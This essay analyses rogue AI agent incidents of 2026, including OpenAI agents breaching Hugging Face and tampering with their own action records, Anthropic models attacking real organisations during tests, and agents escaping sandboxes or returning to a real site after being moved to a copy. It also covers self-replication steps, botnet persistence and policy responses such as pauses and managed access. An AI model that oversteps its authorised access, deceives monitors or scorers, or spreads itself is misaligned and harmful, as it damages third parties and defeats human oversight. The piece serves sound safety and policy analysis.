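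It isn't clear that anyone stopped the agents. Many of their runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

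By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator rights over a group of computers inside OpenAI. METR's inquiry covered nothing after 13 July, so it does not show how far this access went. Agents in training had been setting up unauthorised message boards since May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe, but the agents in this test ran with reduced safeguards.

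OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations during these tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke into the third organisation but stopped when it recognised that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

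Anthropic first explained that the models had believed they were in a simulation. It later found a fourth case, from January, and decided that this explanation had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. When researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it might do real harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic calls the behaviour reckless, but it found no coordination between agents, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task.

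The UK's AISI reported similar behaviour in August. Its agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, about 8 per cent, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). Anthropic's first search had found only six such runs, about one in 23,500. Neither figure is a good guide to ordinary use, because both come from tests in which the agents were told to hack something.

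By autumn, people outside the large developers were having the same problem. On 25 October, an agent broke into an internal sales tool at the American software company WorkOS. A security researcher who had been testing the agent with a hacking framework called ARTEX said it had escaped from his test environment (Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026)). WorkOS noticed five days later, after the agent had finished copying customers' names, contact details and correspondence. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that an outside firm confirmed the researcher's tool was responsible. The researcher says he has deleted the data.

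In another October case, the research company Trajectory Labs gave about 40 agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, and they began probing Epoch AI's website for administrators' passwords. When researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch and went back to the real one, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. After direct access was blocked, they tried other routes. The instructions explain much of this persistence, but a careless or malicious operator could give the same ones.

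The public record of rogue agent incidents is late and incomplete. The security company Manifold has listed 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that companies took a median of 70 days from the first harmful action to disclose these incidents. At that pace, half of the incidents that began in late October would still be undisclosed at New Year.

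### What an agent needs to support itself

None of these agents had to pay for the computers it started on. To support itself, an agent would need money, compute and a way to avoid shutdown. METR described this danger in 2024 as "rogue replication". Agents might earn money through email fraud, rent chips with it, and spread over many hidden sites so that no single raid could stop them all.

A rogue agent that pays for its own computing would need a substantial income. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server that can run a model like DeepSeek-R1 costs about $210,000 a year. During its attack, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It looked for cryptocurrency and credentials for payment services, but couldn't raise enough money to buy a number. It then found a free email provider instead, so the attack was not a thorough test of its ability to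 make money.

*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland et al., 2025), a set of tests published by AISI, divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying the model's parameters out of its developer's computers, installing them on new ones, and persisting there. The best models at the time could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass strict identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

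Progress since the first tests has been fast. In 2023, researchers found that agents built on GPT-4 and an early Claude could complete only the easiest tasks of this kind. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, success on AISI's tests rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that these gains were measured in controlled, simplified environments, where many of the banks and cloud companies are simulated. AISI also considers failure more informative than success, because a model that cannot do every part probably cannot replicate, while one that can do every part might still be unable to put them together.

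In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether AI agents could combine the steps needed to spread between computers. The agents had to find a flaw in a vulnerable computer, break in, and install a working copy of a model, which could then attack the next computer. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, but it was copying Qwen's parameters, not its own. To copy itself, Opus would first have had to steal its parameters from Anthropic, so the first self-supporting agents are more likely to be open-weight models.

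Whether copies would multiply depends on how long they last. Suppose that a copy can try *m* computers before somebody removes it, and succeeds on each with probability *p*. On average it leaves

R = m × p

successors. The copies die out if R stays below 1 and multiply if it is above 1. At Qwen's 33 per cent, each copy would have to try more than three equally vulnerable computers. Real networks have fewer easy targets than Palisade's test network, and their owners sometimes notice intruders, so both *m* and *p* would probably be lower. One expert told Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks are a more realistic concern for now.

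Anthropic asked in October whether small models could persist on cheap household devices. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a model with nine billion parameters could get itself running on eight of nine types of hardware, taking 28 to 51 hours each time. When it passed notes from one generation to the next, its success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a copy working on one device at a time would have to keep running for roughly 33 to 84 hours to replace itself, not counting the time needed to find the device and break in. A cheap television box can stay infected for much longer than that, even months, without its owner noticing.

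Such a population would be hard to eradicate but slow. Anthropic estimated that a network of hijacked devices as large as the real botnet Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies, with the combined computing power of at most 40 H100 chips, or five ordinary AI servers. The copies could still do damage. In 2016 the Mirai botnet, which also ran on household devices, cut many people off from Amazon and Twitter without any AI.

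Only one model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole cycle, on simulated devices left open to intrusion. Botnet researcher Michael Bailey objected in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that breaking in was trivial. He also considers "self-replicating" misleading, because larger models had to spread themselves over several devices. But he and the other expert in the article expect self-replicating models eventually. Anthropic thinks they may be only months away, and Chris Canal, who runs a company that tests AI models, would have guessed the summer of 2027.

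### The case that it has ended

Drexler's strategy is for people to finish preparing before capable agents act against them. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents could break into a large technology company, but most of the preparation had hardly begun. The earliest of Anthropic's four cases, in January, came about three months before Project Glasswing gave defenders access to Mythos. On this view, preparation has failed to come first, because agents and the tools for defending against them arrived together.

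The incidents also weaken Drexler's distinction between services and agents. OpenAI gave each model a bounded task, as one would give a service, but the models put no limit on what they would do to complete it. If a service can turn into a rogue agent when its task proves impossible, then services are potential rogue agents, and defenders may have to watch the systems they use for defence.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that significant loss of control is already happening, because the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get".

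### The case that it hasn't

These agents had narrow goals that came from their tests. None is known to have kept running, or tried to keep running, on computers it had obtained for itself. Anthropic's models worked for 10 to 34 hours with an open internet connection, and none copied itself elsewhere in the three cases Anthropic described in July. Many of OpenAI's agents interfered with the records of their own actions, but in the cases METR examined they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

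Some of OpenAI's agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help other agents cheat. Several crashed or ended their own runs in the process. An agent whose main goal was to survive would not do this, although a group of agents might still act in ways that keep the group going.

This case has two weak points. First, it claims that people had the agents under control, but nobody at OpenAI intervened during the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' runs would have ended eventually anyway, whereas an agent with a task that lasts for months has no such natural end. Second, a narrow goal doesn't guarantee narrow behaviour. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of Claude were told to rewrite the same program in different languages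 and ended up attacking one another with self-replicating malware. They didn't need a wish to survive to do this, because each had a task that the others were undoing.

On balance, the head start has ended for the first row of the table and probably not for the others. Companies that connect poorly protected systems to the internet can no longer expect to repair those systems before agents find them. WorkOS had left an old internal tool exposed, and an agent that nobody had aimed at it took the data. But the incidents provide no evidence that an agent could survive a determined effort to remove it, let alone kill people around the world. There may still be time to prepare against pathogens, for example.

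### What would settle it?

If an agent were still running a month after its operators tried to shut it down, on computers it had stolen or paid for itself, that would show that the second and third end points had passed too. A month is arbitrary, but it is long enough that the agent would have to pay a bill or replace some lost copies. It would be especially worrying if new copies were appearing faster than people could remove them.

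The absence of such a case is weaker evidence, because a surviving agent would have reason to stay hidden, its network traffic might look like an ordinary criminal's, and companies are slow to disclose what they find.

Researchers could learn more by putting agents in a sealed imitation of the internet with an impossible task, some money and a few unguarded servers, letting them spread, and then announcing that the task was over. If the agents shut down their copies, that would support the view that their goals end with the test. If they kept the copies running or hid them, that would suggest that only a lack of opportunity had prevented lasting independence. METR has proposed that investigators ask after every serious incident whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances (The Decoder). Its own inquiry into the July attack did not cover that question.

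The experiment would not be conclusive. In Anthropic's replications, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. However, Mythos 5 also said its surroundings were simulated when they were real.

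## Can the head start be made longer?

People can gain time by starting to build defences before a dangerous capability exists, or by delaying the date when hostile agents get it.

A delay helps most if defenders don't have to wait too. If only attackers wait, L grows by the length of the delay. If everyone waits, L stays the same, and the extra time is useful only for work that doesn't need the new capability.

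Suppose that a defence takes 20 months to build, that the last six months of work need a new AI model, and that attackers will get this model eight months after defenders do. Defenders who start when they receive the model will finish a year after attackers get it. If they start 12 months earlier, they will finish just in time. A two-month pause for everybody would let them do 14 months of work in advance and finish with two months to spare. A longer pause wouldn't help any further, because all the remaining work would need the model.

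A general pause helps more when the danger is the new model itself. In that case, defenders have to rely on the AI services they already have, and each month without the new model gives them another month to use those services.

### Starting before the capability arrives

Developers can sometimes predict a dangerous capability before it arrives. In an uplift trial, for example, they measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, such as planning to make a bioweapon. When Toner wrote about adaptation buffers in 2025, she thought that models able to help novices make known pathogens were already close enough for work on defences to begin. OpenAI had recently said that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. A government that had started buying respirators then would have gained more than a year and a half by the end of 2026.

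A forecast saves time only if someone acts on it. In May 2025, Ee, Kraprayoon and their colleagues proposed that AI developers give organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation early access to models that find software flaws. All three became partners in Project Glasswing 11 months later. Mythos could not have been used any sooner, but someone could have spent those months hiring reviewers and paying maintainers, whose shortage later delayed the repairs.

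Companies may also withhold warnings from governments. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) suggest in *The Next Mythos Moments* that executives who found dangerous biological capabilities in an unreleased model might hesitate to tell a government that was likely to overreact. Officials would then have less time to prepare. A legal duty to report such findings would help without delaying anyone's research.

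### Giving defenders the model first

Ee and Kraprayoon call their broader strategy differential access. It aims to give defenders the largest possible advantage over attackers by keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers and helping defenders use them. Their 2025 proposal would leave weak capabilities open to everyone, control access to stronger ones, and reserve the most dangerous for a few defenders.

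Developers have applied the idea differently. Anthropic at first gave Mythos to a small group, while OpenAI offered its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to a wider range of defenders and gave more access to those it trusted more. OpenAI called this "controlled acceleration".

Glasswing's partners had about nine weeks before Anthropic released a model of the same class. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks might have been enough for defenders. That is plausible for Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, which could repair their own software, but volunteer maintainers still had not patched most of the reported flaws after seven months.

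One company's restrictions also delay attackers only until another company releases an equally capable model. If the first company plans to restrict its model for 90 days but a rival releases an equivalent on day 40, attackers wait only 40 days. Managed access does not hold back a rogue agent that is itself the restricted model.

### Government review and the June restrictions

A government can ask every developer to wait. President Trump took a step towards this on 2 June 2026 with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told officials to create a classified test of hacking ability, which the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

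How much time this gains, and for whom, depends on whether the developer delays public release. If it doesn't, the government gets its 30 days and private defenders get 30 days less. If it delays release by 30 days, private defenders keep their full head start and the government gets an extra month.

The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. PBS reported that a longer review might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry. Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary scheme, but in August the administration declined to publish it, according to Leicht's *Locked Down*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much time the scheme has gained.

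Less than two weeks after the order, the administration went much further. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that it banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June. In his own later essay, Leicht describes the first measure as export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. Either way, the restrictions lasted roughly two to three weeks.

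They probably did not lengthen the head start at all. To the extent that the ban also cut off defenders, defenders lost as much time as attackers. The administration did use the time to examine Anthropic's safeguards, and it accepted Fable 5 only after the company showed how its filters made the model refuse dangerous requests.

Some officials wanted a stricter system. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, called for developers to prove models safe before release, as drug companies must do with new drugs. Such a rule could delay a model much longer, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that some of the most serious risks may come from models that companies use internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were nearly all copies of an unreleased model, so a rule about releases would not have delayed them.

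### Pauses inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their own work after that attack.

| Pause in 2026 | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | 2 weeks | reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
| Anthropic, summer | several weeks | outside hacking tests and higher-risk training environments |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | training and internal use of its most capable models |

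On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI says the summer pause never stopped all research. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and that many tasks involving its Astra model would stay paused until they met stricter security rules.

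OpenAI's September pause in training began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI used its 11-day training pause to let teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, but that it found no route they "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training.

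One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security flaw, but had not released a new version. Eleven days was enough to find such problems, but perhaps not all. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

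OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If the time horizon of its models would otherwise have doubled every four months, and all progress stopped during the pauses, the horizon would be about 13 per cent shorter than it would have been without them. The true effect was probably smaller, since some research continued.

These pauses did give OpenAI time for containment, which matters most if the rogue agent is the newest model. OpenAI could do that work with its own staff, on its own computers, without anyone else's permission. The new safeguards could also slow later research a little, since monitoring OpenAI's models takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running them, by the company's estimate.

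### Slowing the whole frontier

A much longer delay would need several companies to slow down together. Amodei (2026) called for this on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a lasting botnet. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

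His plan has three steps:

- companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's essay also links to an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Zvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have in practice given evaluators less than full employee-like access.

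Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but he gives no calculation showing that his three steps would achieve it. He wants to spend the time mainly on alignment, making AI systems behave as people intend. He thinks the six-month pause that an open letter requested in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. This argument doesn't apply to other preparations. Governments could have used those six months to order respirators or extend sewage monitoring.

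In November he proposed a more specific limit. If a new model was significantly more capable than earlier ones, everyone would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

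| Waiting period for each improved model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The second delay is longer, presumably because more models have to wait before AI reaches the later milestone.

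Stopping only one part of the work gains much less time. In the same model, postponing a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days if other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Even the 90-day wait would gain less than half a year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and favors pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that AI will bring great benefits. He also believes companies can build it safely.

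### Can a capability be held back for good?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed trying to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other malicious people indefinitely. As Toner describes their non-proliferation plan, governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect their models' parameters from theft, and technical safeguards would stop models from helping with attacks.

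Toner objects that any fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares this to a world in which bomb-makers needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

As an invented example, suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million at first, and that the cost falls by two-thirds each year. It would be about $11 million after two years, $1.2 million after four and $137,000 after six. A government that began by watching a few large companies would eventually have to watch many small businesses and private individuals.

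One reply is that defenders may need only a short delay. Toner finds that many people who argue for non-proliferation actually want something much more limited, such as holding back open releases of new capabilities by a year or two, which she supports. She also thinks some of the proposed controls could serve a different purpose. For example, export controls on chips can't stop someone from assembling eight of them in a basement, but they can limit how many organisations can train frontier models.

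If open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months, a further year's delay would give defenders 16 to 19 months against attackers who depend on those models. But the leading open-weight models are Chinese, according to Leicht. An American rule could make them harder to use in the United States but could not stop their developers from publishing them elsewhere.

### Who loses access, and who carries on?

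Managed access may provide no head start for defenders outside the chosen group. If a hospital first gets a model when it is generally released, some attackers will get it the same day. The hospital benefits from the head start only if its software suppliers had the model earlier and have already repaired their products. Ee and Kraprayoon note that Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American companies, although many important parts of the internet lie elsewhere. They add that restrictions also delay a model's benefits and make it hard for outsiders to check the developer's claims about it.

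Admitting more defenders also makes it more likely that an attacker will gain access through one of them. Suppose each organisation had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of letting an attacker use its access (an invented figure). The chance of at least one such failure would be about 5 per cent with 50 organisations, 18 per cent with 200, and over 99 per cent with 5,000. Developers can reduce this risk by monitoring how each organisation uses the model, or by giving smaller organisations finished repair tools instead of the model itself.

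Delays also give power to whoever controls access. Leicht worries that intelligence agencies will be tempted to prolong reviews once they see each model first and decide in secret which ones need review. He proposes that outside evaluators and Congress share the work. The delay may still be worthwhile, but whoever extends it should have to explain why each time.

Rivals may also refuse to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. If one country slows down alone, the time gained can't be much longer than its lead. For example, a 12-month slowdown by a country with a seven-month lead gains at most seven months before a rival reaches the same level, provided the rival's pace doesn't change.

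If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too, since they may have learned a great deal from American models. Zvi doubts China would push the frontier much further if American companies stopped. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would try to preserve the lead with tighter chip controls and better protection against theft and distillation.

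Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) suggests that little of the head start may remain, because companies were soon using Chinese open-weight models with "Mythos-like capabilities". It gives no evidence for this. It names two models, and AISI's results contradict the claim for one of them, GLM-5.2, which fell well short of Mythos in a long simulated attack.

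### Time that nobody uses

Ee and Kraprayoon compare restrictions on frontier models to China's zero-Covid policy. Early lockdowns eliminated the virus in China, and people could travel freely within the country for the next two years. But Chinese vaccines were weaker than the best Western ones, and too few elderly people took them. When the government ended the policy, the virus spread through a poorly protected population and killed large numbers of people.

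The lockdowns gave China the time they were meant to provide. China also had vaccines, and could have used the two years to vaccinate more old people and obtain better vaccines. Software owners can make the same mistake by leaving available patches uninstalled while attackers still lack the newest models. A head start from AI restrictions may be less dependable than the lockdowns, because a theft or a rival's release could end it without warning, whereas the Chinese government could still choose when to lift its rules.

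To avoid wasting the head start, Ee and Kraprayoon want a programme like Operation Warp Speed, which helped the United States produce Covid-19 vaccines quickly. Governments would promise to buy defensive tools that met set standards, so that companies would have a reason to build them before there were other customers. Banks and pension funds could help pay, since they would lose money if the software they depend on failed. The June order includes some related measures, such as a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes, and help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools.

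OpenAI imposed its September pause itself, did the repairs and decided when it was ready to resume. But a government that delays a model can't make thousands of hospitals and water companies finish their repairs by the same date, so it would need to pay for much of that work and check what they had installed before letting the restriction expire.
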